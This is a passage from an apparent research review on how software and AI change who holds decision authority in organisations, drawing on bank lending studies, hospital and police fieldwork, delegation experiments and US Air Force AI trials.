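Scores could plausibly centralise lending, because a regional manager can't count the tables in a restaurant but can read a number. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) provides some evidence for this premise. It covers all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank's Argentine business in 1998. Loan officers collected audited financial figures for each company and rated it from 1 to 7 on qualities such as the professionalism of its management. The bank's rules assigned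 each application to one of five approval levels before the officer began the detailed review.

At the upper three levels, the size of the approved loan depended less on the loan officer's ratings and more on the audited figures. This held when Liberti and Mian compared clients of the same loan officer, so the difference can't be due only to better officers handling the cases approved at lower levels. It also held when they controlled for the company characteristics that determined the approval level.

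Physical distance seems to explain much of the difference. Approvers at the second level always worked in the loan officer's branch, and they used the officer's ratings much as the officer would have. At the third level, 17 companies had an approver in the same branch and 37 had one elsewhere. The approvers elsewhere relied less on the officer's judgement and more on the figures. Officers with at least seven years at the bank lost less influence, perhaps because senior colleagues had learned how to interpret their ratings.

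This complicates the idea that whoever writes the summary controls the decision, because a distant superior who can't examine the evidence behind a judgement may discount it. Software could reduce this discounting by making judgements look like measurements. BancaMia's score, for instance, drew partly on loan officers' impressions of how well organised a business was. A distant approver might ignore an officer who writes "seems well organised" but trust a default probability based partly on the same opinion.

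Liberti, Seru and Vig (2021), in *Information, Credit, and Organization*, found that better data can move decisions either up or down a hierarchy. In July 1998, Argentina expanded its credit registry, a database that lets banks see how other lenders rate a borrower, to cover many smaller debtors. The study followed a large multinational bank before and after the change. For borrowers whose information had just become visible, the approval level fell by more than half a layer on average, and loan officers began to settle cases that had typically gone to a division manager. There was no similar change for borrowers who had been in the registry all along.

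Contrary to the average, decisions moved up for the roughly 9% of borrowers whom other banks rated worse than this bank had. The registry worked rather like an approval threshold, with reassuring cases going to junior staff and worrying ones to their superiors.

This case also helps to distinguish better information from overload as reasons for delegation. The bank moved loan officers out of the divisions most affected by the registry, and those who remained handled about twice as many borrowers each. Division managers therefore gave up approvals while they had fewer subordinates, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model superiors lose control as they gain subordinates. Managers did take on other work, and their programmes to find new clients almost doubled in divisions that dealt only with newly visible borrowers. Liberti and colleagues suggest that this may have helped to convince loan officers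 that managers wouldn't interfere. That would be a kind of overload, but the bank could accept it because the officers now had better information.

Leaving decisions to junior staff isn't always best, even for the bank. *How organizational hierarchy affects information production* (2019) examined a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. Adding hierarchy to a branch restricted credit, worsened loan performance and made contracts more standardised. But hierarchical branches did better where corruption was high, which fits the prediction that delegation works less well when subordinates' goals differ from their superiors'.

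### Flatter firms and missing juniors

Research on AI in firms covers far more people than the bank studies, but it mostly counts jobs. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, combined résumés with job advertisements to measure how much US firms invested in AI and how their workforces changed. They report that firms that invested more developed flatter hierarchies, as the share of junior workers rose and the shares in middle management and senior roles fell. The résumés covered 64% of US employees as of 2018, according to Fedyk (2024) in *AI, Firms, and Workers*, but the data predate tools like ChatGPT.

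Newer studies, by contrast, link generative AI to falling employment among junior and young workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, and counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Junior employment fell sharply after firms adopted it. AI World, a website that summarised an earlier version of the study, reports that junior hiring at these firms slowed from the first quarter of 2023 while senior employment kept growing. Lodefalk (2026) cites a similar result from payroll data, a 16% fall in employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI.

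These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Babina and colleagues. In the earlier period, investing in AI largely meant hiring people with AI skills, many of whom may have started in junior jobs. Generative AI can do some of the work juniors used to do. Firms advertising for AI integrators may also have been changing in other ways, for example by cutting entry-level recruitment after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

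The more recent evidence is also mixed. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured what 21,559 US firms spent on AI, using card and payment records from the finance company Ramp. At the firms that spent most, total employment grew by roughly 10% after adoption and entry-level headcount by 12%. Low spenders saw no clear change in total employment. Firms that pay for a lot of AI may have been growing quickly anyway, and Ramp's customers may not be typical. Still, it is too early to assume that firms that adopt generative AI always end up with fewer junior staff.

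If firms stop hiring junior staff, decisions can still move to the juniors who remain. For example, ten juniors might each settle 20 cases a day. If six leave without being replaced and software lets the other four settle 50 each, the juniors still settle 200 cases a day as a group, but each one decides two and a half times as many as before. The Argentine loan officers were in a similar position. The affected divisions had fewer people, and each officer had more borrowers and more power to approve loans.

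That works only if four people can properly check 50 cases each. If they can't, the software settles most of the cases in practice. Or the firm might give the software to its senior staff, who would generate and approve the candidates themselves. Senior staff would then be making decisions that juniors used to make, and there may no longer be a second person to notice mistakes. The payroll would have six fewer juniors in all of these scenarios.

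A rising share of junior workers is just as hard to interpret, because hiring can make a hierarchy look flatter without changing who has the right to make decisions. If a firm with 60 junior employees, 30 middle managers and 10 senior staff hires 40 junior engineers, the junior share rises from 60% to 71% and the middle-management share falls from 30% to 21%.

Removing a layer of managers also doesn't show whether authority has moved up or down. Suppose a director has five managers, each with eight staff, and the firm removes the managers, leaving the director with 40 direct reports. Authority has moved down if the staff take over the managers' decisions, but formal authority has moved up if the director insists on approving everything the managers used to approve. A director that busy may soon approve decisions without checking them.

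Recent work on management layers hasn't resolved this. Banerjee and colleagues model how AI could make flatter hierarchies cheaper, but they use no data from actual firms and stress that they are not predicting that every firm will flatten. To find out who gained authority, researchers would need records of who approved each case before and after a firm adopted generative AI, like those the banks kept for loans. Code repositories are one of the few places where such records are public.

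## Fieldwork: who gained authority when new systems arrived

Where an organisation keeps no such records, a researcher can still observe how people make decisions. Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) is the best-known attempt. He followed two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as each began using a CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays.

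### The same scanner in two hospitals

According to *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004), Barley shadowed radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and technologists, who run the machines, before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards. He sorted their exchanges into recurring "scripts", such as a radiologist giving an order without a reason or a technologist discreetly teaching a radiologist. He also tracked the percentage of operational decisions (how to run the scans) that radiologists made.

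Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who didn't. For three weeks the radiologist explained what he wanted, the technologists showed that they could do it, and he gave them more discretion. In the fourth week, five radiologists who were inexperienced with CT began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now had to teach their superiors, and some radiologists asked them what a scan showed, though interpreting scans was supposed to be the radiologists' expertise. The radiologists became anxious and sometimes blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually the radiologists withdrew to their office to avoid these encounters, and the technologists made routine scanning decisions without them.

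Urban staffed its CT scanner with an experienced radiologist it had recruited, one of its own radiologists who had kept up with the research, and eight technologists trained on other equipment. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, contradicted their own earlier orders and often took over the controls. After four weeks they tried staying away so that the technologists would become more independent. But the technologists had never seen any method in the orders, so they kept coming to the office to ask what to do. This irritated the doctors, who went back to the scanner two weeks later. Technologists made an appreciable share of the decisions only after the hospital had transferred the four technologists the doctors thought least competent and radiologists new to CT had started to rotate through. Even then, doctors stayed nearby to guide the scans.

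Barley concluded that Suburban's doctors had given up more of the scanning decisions than Urban's, and he thought that the distribution of expertise explained much of the difference. Technological determinism, the view that a technology's properties determine how people organise the work around it, does not fully explain this difference, because the two departments were similar and had the same machine.

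The statistical part of Barley's argument is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalysed Barley's data after applying a transformation often used for percentages, and fitted a curve where Barley had fitted a straight line. Hunter found no difference in how fast the departments decentralised or how many phases they went through. The departments could still have ended up with different arrangements if they started from different points, and Barley's account of the daily exchanges doesn't depend on the regressions. But Hunter's result makes it harder to rule out that the scanner pushed both hospitals in the same direction.

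Suburban's new radiologists outranked the technologists but often couldn't tell a good scanning decision from a bad one, so control went to the technologists, who could. This fits Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, although the radiologists lost it through inexperience rather than overload. Urban's failed experiment suggests that subordinates need knowledge as well as permission to decide. The doctors there offered the technologists discretion, but the technologists gave it back because they hadn't been taught enough to use it.

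Doctors in both hospitals still made the diagnosis, the more consequential decision, though some of Suburban's doctors relied on the technologists' readings of scans.

### Radiologists with a machine's second opinion

More than three decades later, radiologists were working with software that produced diagnoses. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork in a large US teaching hospital, covering 40 radiologists and more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments had AI tools that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own view before looking at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed.

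| Department | Images the doctor could examine | What usually happened after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | A detailed CT scan in thin slices, viewable from several angles | The doctor re-examined the spot and often changed the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Eight mammogram images, with ultrasound for some patients | The doctor glanced at the marked area and dismissed it |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook | The doctor kept the first estimate or moved towards the tool's |

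Only the lung radiologists consistently both questioned the tool's results and used them. In one case the tool marked three possible nodules that a doctor hadn't flagged. He went back through the scan, accepted two and rejected the third. Overruling the tool also seemed useful to these doctors, because they were more confident in a diagnosis after working out what the tool might have picked up.

Each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They had seen the tool mark harmless tissue for years, and most had concluded that it wasn't worth their time.

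The breast radiologists were badly overloaded, but when they were short of time they relied on their own judgement instead of the machine's, which is almost the reverse of perfunctory approval. The order of the work probably explains much of this. They had already read the images, so ignoring the tool added no work, whereas accepting another mark could mean calling a patient back for tests. They were also responsible for the result. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz 2019), an earlier paper on the same hospital, describes radiologists who worried that colleagues would find their mistakes in the archive or that patients would sue. An approver who sees only a program's shortlist has no earlier judgement to rely on, so overload could make them defer to the program more.

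The bone-age tool was closer to that situation, because it entered its estimate in the doctor's draft report. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, doctors in the two departments that didn't question the results either ignored them or accepted them without much reflection. The departments may have differed less sharply than that, though. In the 2019 paper, a bone-age radiologist who had estimated 8 to 9 years saw that the tool's estimate was closer to 10, went back to the textbook to find out why, and kept her own estimate.

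The lung radiologists did more checking partly because CT gave them more to check with. Time can't be the whole explanation, since they were under heavy pressure too. A doctor could follow a suspicious white dot through neighbouring slices to see whether it was a blood vessel, and compare it with earlier scans. The tool was as opaque as the others, but it identified a specific place where the doctor could look for independent evidence. This suggests that an approver may not need to know how a machine reached its conclusion if there is another practical way to test it.

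It isn't clear which department made the best use of its tool, because the researchers lacked full information on patients' later outcomes. The tools don't seem to have moved decisions between ranks. Lebovitz and colleagues found that senior and junior radiologists used them similarly, although the 2019 paper mentions differences by expertise for certain tools.

### The officers who chose the hotspots

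Low-status staff clearly gained influence in the Dutch police, partly because machines generated too many options. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) is an interim report on a study of predictive policing in one large city, based on 23 months of fieldwork and 410 hours of observation. The fieldwork lasted 31 months in all, according to the final article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

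The police used software called the Criminal Anticipation System, or CAS. It divides the map into squares 125 metres across and the day into four-hour blocks, then estimates the chance of a crime such as burglary in each square during each block. A data scientist in the force, whom the researchers call Dennis, built it with 50 variables, including past crimes, family income and the distance to the nearest known burglar. The resulting heat map is supposed to help managers decide where and when to send patrols.

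Dennis and the police managers expected patrol officers to ignore a map that came without an explanation. They gave the job of explaining it to the "information officers", who until then had gathered files on request. The post had low status, and one information officer described it as a shelter for officers with back problems or illnesses. In 2013 the police renamed these staff "intelligence officers" and asked them to interpret the predictions and suggest responses.

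Explaining the map also required choosing among its predictions. The map regularly marked whole districts as hotspots, and some predictions made no sense, such as car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed. Patrols also had to respond to accidents and other unexpected events, so they could cover only a few of the predicted locations.

In November 2017, an intelligence officer named Louisa was choosing between two hotspots that appeared all the time and two new ones. She and a colleague, Ben, picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the usual places. Intelligence officers then condensed their choices into a single slide and sometimes added possible suspects from other databases. This is a clear case of uncertainty absorption, since the audience couldn't easily tell what had come from the software and what from Louisa.

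Managers gave these selections more weight. By the end of the first year of observation, the commander was meeting an intelligence officer every morning to hear which crimes, places and times to emphasise in the briefing. At a briefing in June 2018, some officers objected to a suspect on the slide, saying that he was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him merely for causing a nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the intelligence department would surely have a reasonable link. But Louisa had found the suspect herself and added him by hand.

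In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules. In the Dutch briefings, some of that authority extended to choices the machine hadn't made. Patrol officers told the researchers that CAS was too complex for them to question, and one considered local officers' advice subjective by comparison.

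Managers gained authority as well. Neighbourhood officers used to write the weekly to-do lists for patrols. After CAS arrived, these lists came to seem messy and idiosyncratic, and managers took over writing them, with the intelligence officers as their main source. Managers now had formal authority over the lists, but much of the real authority moved sideways from the local officers, who knew the neighbourhoods, to the intelligence officers, who knew the software.

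The intelligence officers did more than pass on the machine's predictions. They could drop a hotspot and had enough time to discuss which one. But they didn't know which variables had produced a prediction, and keeping patrol officers interested is a weak reason for sending them to one street instead of another. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman argue in *Predictive policing ontcijferd* that the results can take months of work and also depend on the judgement of patrol officers, managers and the municipality.

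The interim report doesn't establish whether any of this sent police to better places. Its observations cover station work, briefings and team meetings, so they are better evidence of what patrol officers heard than of what they did on patrol.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Frontline staff often have a lot of discretion that a new system could take away. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers effectively make policy through how they treat individual people. Written rules can't anticipate every situation, supervisors see only some of the work, and there are usually more cases than anyone has time for. So staff develop their own routines for deciding whom to stop, help or believe. If Lipsky is right, frontline staff held much of the real authority in these organisations before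 any software arrived.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that automation takes discretion away from caseworkers. Using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples, they distinguished three kinds of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide individual cases themselves. In a screen-level one, they enter the facts into a computer that structures or largely determines the decision. In a system-level one, the computer settles routine cases. Discretion then belongs mainly to the people who design the system, including the lawyers and programmers who translate legislation into software.

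Suppose students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. A caseworker could decide whether that includes someone who spends four nights a week with their parents and the rest at a friend's flat. If the software uses only the registered address, its designers have already decided that case and every similar one, and a sympathetic employee at the counter may be unable to change the result.

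This is the strongest sociological alternative to the claim that decisions move down to junior staff. On this account, software could multiply the decisions an organisation makes while leaving junior staff with fewer of them. A study of ranks could also easily miss some of the people with authority, since a programmer may be junior on the organisation chart and still set a rule for a whole country. The stakes can be high, as with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits.

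The argument works best when a case depends on facts that a computer already has, such as a car's speed and number plate. CAS, by contrast, produced suggestions, and far too many of them. Dennis had considerable influence because he chose the variables, but the intelligence officers still had to choose among the hotspots on the map. If he had made the map show only the two highest-scoring squares, he would have made much of that choice for them.

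So junior staff can keep their discretion when there is an excess of candidates, and lose it when the threshold is strict. Both might happen in the same organisation if it first lets operators pick from a long list, then becomes uneasy about how they pick and asks the designers for a shorter one. Researchers who left before that change would conclude that authority had moved down, and would miss its later shift to the people who set the rules.

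### Generative AI in a marketing firm

There is still little fieldwork on how generative AI affects who has the right to decide. *AI Adoption and the Autonomy-Authority Gap* (Kosenko, 2026), a master's thesis, studies the marketing company dentsu Ukraine through a survey of 182 employees and ten interviews. Greater use of AI was associated with more autonomy in preparing decisions, but the formal authority to make them remained largely centralised. Employees skilled with AI gained informal influence whatever their position. The company's policies lagged behind employees' use of AI, and it relied more on secure tools than on written rules.

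This somewhat resembles the Dutch police case, where the people who prepared the decision gained influence over it while their superiors kept the right to make it. The evidence is much weaker, though, because the thesis, like the survey of plant managers, relies on people's own accounts of how much say they have, and the keenest AI users may have had more autonomy and influence to begin with.

It's also unclear how far the result would apply to AI agents. If employees gain influence by preparing decisions, an agent that prepares them by itself could reduce that influence. But somebody has to instruct the agent and choose which of its results to pass on, and that person could be in much the same position as Louisa.

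### Access and the choice of sites

Researchers can study only the organisations that let them in, and those may be unusually confident about their technology. Researchers also tend to go where a system is in use. The Dutch police were already extending CAS across the country during the fieldwork, and the hospital's lung and breast departments had bought their tools several years earlier. An organisation that abandoned a system after a month would be unlikely to appear in this kind of research, so the findings probably make new technology look more influential than it usually is.

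The samples are small as well. The interim police report draws on formal interviews with only three intelligence officers, though the researchers observed much more of their work. Lebovitz and colleagues compared three departments that differed in workloads, images and diseases, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. These studies are good evidence that a particular shift in authority can happen and of how it happened, but not of how common it is. None of them varied the number of candidates while keeping the staff and deadlines the same.

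They are most useful for finding influence that approval records miss, such as Louisa's addition of a suspect to the slide.

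## Experiments on people judging many proposals

Experimenters can change the number of proposals, the advice that comes with them or the rules for approving them, while keeping the staff and the deadline the same. Most have studied how well one person reviews a proposal, and few have studied who in a hierarchy ends up deciding.

### Superiors who won't delegate

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. The 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. A superior and a subordinate see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one pays the superior 40 points, another pays the subordinate 40, and the rest pay nothing.

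The superior starts with the right to choose a card and decides whether to give that right to the subordinate. Each player then pays for a chance of seeing every card. A 50% chance costs about 6 points, and certainty costs 25. The player without the right to choose recommends a card, and the other player picks one.

In two versions of the game, the subordinate's favourite card gave the superior 35 points, almost as much as the superior's own favourite. In theory, superiors should always delegate in these versions. They delegated in only 35.5% of rounds in one and 42.7% in the other, although those who delegated earned on average 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who didn't.

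Pessimism about subordinates can't explain why superiors kept authority. Fehr and colleagues asked superiors how hard they expected the subordinate to search, and given those expectations, most of the superiors who kept authority would have earned more by delegating. The reluctance to delegate persisted with experience. In a 50-round version with a bigger reward for delegating, superiors delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

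Part of the explanation seems to be that superiors dislike being overruled by a subordinate. A superior who delegates may still find the best card and then have to watch the subordinate choose a different one. Superiors who had just been through this were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had seen nothing, even though the payoff was the same. Superiors delegated more often when the researchers kept them from seeing the cards after delegating, even though delegating paid less.

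This is good evidence that people resist handing decisions down openly. But when the same superiors kept the right to choose and hadn't seen the cards, they gave up control less visibly, by following the subordinate's recommendation 94% of the time. This was sensible because in the game, as in the model, superiors did better by accepting the subordinate's favourite than by doing without it.

Players with the right to choose also searched more than the theory predicts, while 30% to 50% of those without it didn't search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing. Junior staff whose boss is too busy to interfere may therefore investigate less than the overload model predicts, unless they also get the formal right to decide.

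Real organisations may keep too much authority at the top as well. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* reports a field experiment by Bandiera, Best and colleagues with 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Shifting authority from the officers' monitors to the officers cut the prices they paid by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Moving a decision down the hierarchy can evidently improve it when the approver causes delays, at least for purchases whose price and quality someone can check.

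### Six thousand solutions in an hour

Neither of those experiments gave anyone many proposals. The US Air Force did in 2025, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team took part in the second trial, in Las Vegas. They watched crews choose weapons for already identified targets and spent two weeks building software to help.

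The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working without it. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person reading one company's solutions as they arrived would have had about 0.6 seconds for each.

The software was about as accurate as the crews. In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would include 90 bad ones. A crew that needed only one good option could ignore most of the list, but an organisation that wanted to act on many options would have serious difficulty checking them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, was enthusiastic about giving commanders the options to carry out several attacks at once.

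In the third trial, in September, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven development teams on whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and surveillance it would need. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports for the Air Force that the software took less than a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

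These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, and the official accounts don't explain who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Reports of errors also differ. The War Zone headlined its article on the second trial *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, but Ohlund said his team saw no false outputs in the third.

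Nobody seems to have published data on who made the final choice. Ohlund said the technology still allowed humans to make it, and one lieutenant described the software's plans as a starting point to build from. These comments don't establish how often crews took the machine's first suggestion, or whether a more senior officer ever saw the options they discarded. Researchers collected data on workload and team dynamics in the second trial, so they may have some of the answers.

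### Screening proposals with a machine's advice

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, measured how much a machine's advice changed people's choices. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose, on the first round of a competition for ideas to make health care fairer. In this round, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 proposals met a minimum standard. Some criteria were objective, and others depended on the screener's opinion.

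One experiment randomly assigned screeners to judge proposals alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it. Screeners who saw recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who worked alone. Adding written reasons did not change how often screeners followed recommendations based on objective criteria, but it made them 12 percentage points more likely to follow those based on subjective criteria.

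GPT-4's reasons were plausible arguments for its recommendation, but they did not necessarily describe how it had produced that recommendation. A proposal could still be good even if a screener found the reasons for rejecting it convincing, because there are convincing arguments against many good proposals.

Experts and volunteers responded to the AI in much the same way. An "expert" was anyone connected with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, so the comparison didn't test the effect of rank. Still, the similarity is a reason to doubt that sending a case to someone more experienced will always produce a more independent judgement.

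People often agree with software without having seen its advice, so the rate of agreement can overstate the software's influence. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary from August 2026, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 54% of the time when they didn't. If those numbers are right, the recommendation changed the outcome in roughly a fifth of cases.

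*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 3,002 decisions, found that both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. The written reasons made people more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions any further. Okoone, however, says that the reasons removed the improvement altogether. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the reasons led screeners to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel wanted to advance.

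Wrong rejections are especially hard to correct because senior reviewers may never see the rejected proposals. At MIT Solve, the screeners kept the formal right to decide at this stage, but the AI gained some actual control over their decisions.

Screeners didn't always defer, however. Mouse-click data showed that those who engaged more with a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with reasons. Engaging more may have led them to disagree, or they may have engaged more because they already disagreed.

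### What organisations overlook in a crowd

Each of Lane and colleagues' screeners made only about 13 decisions, and the researchers didn't test whether having more proposals to judge would have changed those decisions. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) provides better evidence on that, although it is observational. Piezunka and Dahlander tracked how 922 organisations handled 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. Organisations paid less attention to suggestions that were distant from what they already knew, on three measures of distance. This bias was stronger when they had more suggestions.

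In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares handling a large number of suggestions to returning from a week's holiday to a full inbox and answering the easiest emails first. Many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions. Staff who have to meet that quota from a huge pile will tend to choose the suggestions that are easiest to carry out.

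Nobody assigned the number of suggestions at random, so crowding may not be the whole cause. For example, a popular campaign could attract contributors who know less about the organisation, and their unusual ideas might also be worse. We also can't tell from the results how senior the people who chose were.

If crowding does have this effect, having many candidates could change decisions without shifting them to more senior or junior staff. A headquarters with 600 possible targets might still make every choice itself, but mostly choose targets that resemble last week's.

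### Rare faults are easier to miss

Visual-search experiments suggest that people checking a long list also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In these experiments, people look for a particular object in a series of images, such as a weapon in baggage X-rays. After many harmless bags, they tend to give up sooner on each one and need more evidence before they report a weapon.

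In an invented example, a program produces 600 candidates, of which 60 are unsound, and a reviewer who misses 20% of the unsound ones catches 48 and lets 12 through. The program then improves so that only 12 candidates are unsound, but the reviewer now misses half of them. Fewer unsound candidates get through, 6 instead of 12, but the reviewer catches only 6 instead of 48, so the outcome depends much more on the software. It is uncertain whether the rarity of faults raises the miss rate as much for code reviewers or targeting officers as it does for people searching images.

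Incentives may make this worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. A firm might then rationally choose less reliable software to keep its reviewers alert, or stop paying for careful review and accept occasional failures.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people check software less when it is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality. Those with the weaker system spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

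The benefit for accuracy is much less clear. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself. If these figures are comparable, recruiters who used the better AI must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, and would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more, although the usual worry is that people defer to machines too much.

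### Ten aircraft and a few seconds each

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment on military decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people's reliance on AI depends on what they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a job they say relatively low-level military personnel would do. After answering, participants usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

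People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. So a brief introduction to AI could conceivably make a junior operator rely on it more.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the exercise with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey. Each participant judged ten aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

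When the AI was wrong and participants could have checked its answer against a guide, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and take this as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis.

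Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish this. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the public did, and were already better at the task during practice, although the analysis adjusts for that last difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military at the moment.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Whoever certifies a system may therefore influence what operators do with its advice, even without any say over individual cases. Kahn and colleagues raise the similar possibility that senior officers could write procedures telling staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who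 followed those procedures would look overly trusting, but the senior officers would have made the decision to trust the AI.

### The missing experiment

This is the most recent experiment of its kind, and it involved only ten aircraft per person and nobody of higher rank. No published experiment seems to have had people of different ranks review hundreds of machine-generated candidates together. Fehr et al. and Best et al. studied what happens when authority moves, but didn't increase the number of proposals. The Air Force increased the number of options, but its published results don't cover who chose among them.

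A good experiment would put real junior and senior staff in teams, with the usual rule that the senior person must approve each candidate. The researchers would randomly assign each team to one of four workloads:

- 12 candidates in six hours, enough for a 30-minute check of each.
- 600 candidates in six hours, or 36 seconds each.
- 12 candidates in seven minutes, which is also about 36 seconds each.
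- 600 candidates in six hours, with a tool that makes checking much faster.

If teams in the second and third groups behave the same way, the time available per candidate matters, rather than the number of candidates. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether easier checking gives control back to approvers. The share of unsound candidates should be the same in every group, for instance one in 12, to keep the prevalence effect out of these comparisons.

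Approvers should also be free to delegate formally or to limit what their subordinates may decide. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) gives managers a similar choice in a laboratory experiment with better-informed workers. If the Zurich results carry over, many approvers will keep the right to decide even when they can no longer use it properly.

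The hardest part is measuring real authority, because an approver who agrees with an operator may have checked the case or just signed. Researchers can test for this by changing a single input at random and seeing whether the final decision changes with it.

| Input that the researchers change | Who has real authority if the final decisions change with it |
|---|---|
| The program's ranking, with the evidence unchanged | The machine |
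| The operator's recommendation, as the approver sees it | The operator |
| The threshold for sending a case to the approver | The rule-setter |
| A piece of evidence that only the approver can open | The approver |

If decisions move to junior staff, the operator's recommendation should have more influence with 600 candidates than with 12. Operators would also have to catch a reasonable share of the unsound candidates themselves.

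The researchers would also need to know whether each decision was right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends recording decision time, how often people correct the system and how serious the errors are. Counting overrides isn't enough, since the review cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which hires tended to be worse when managers made exceptions more often.

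A bank or a software company could probably run this experiment more easily than an army, because it can find out later whether a loan defaulted or a code change failed. An army could use simulated targets, but its officers would know that nobody could die.

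## US strike approvals in Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2019

The US-led air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria is a useful comparison case. Between 2015 and 2017, the power to approve air strikes moved down several ranks, and every documented step came before the US military deployed target-identification software there.

### More expected deaths, higher rank

Before a planned strike, US forces use a computer model to estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure, based on the weapon, the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. As Waldman and Paradis (2022) explain in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, a higher estimate requires the force to take more precautions and, if it is high enough, to get approval from a more senior commander. The military keeps the exact thresholds secret.

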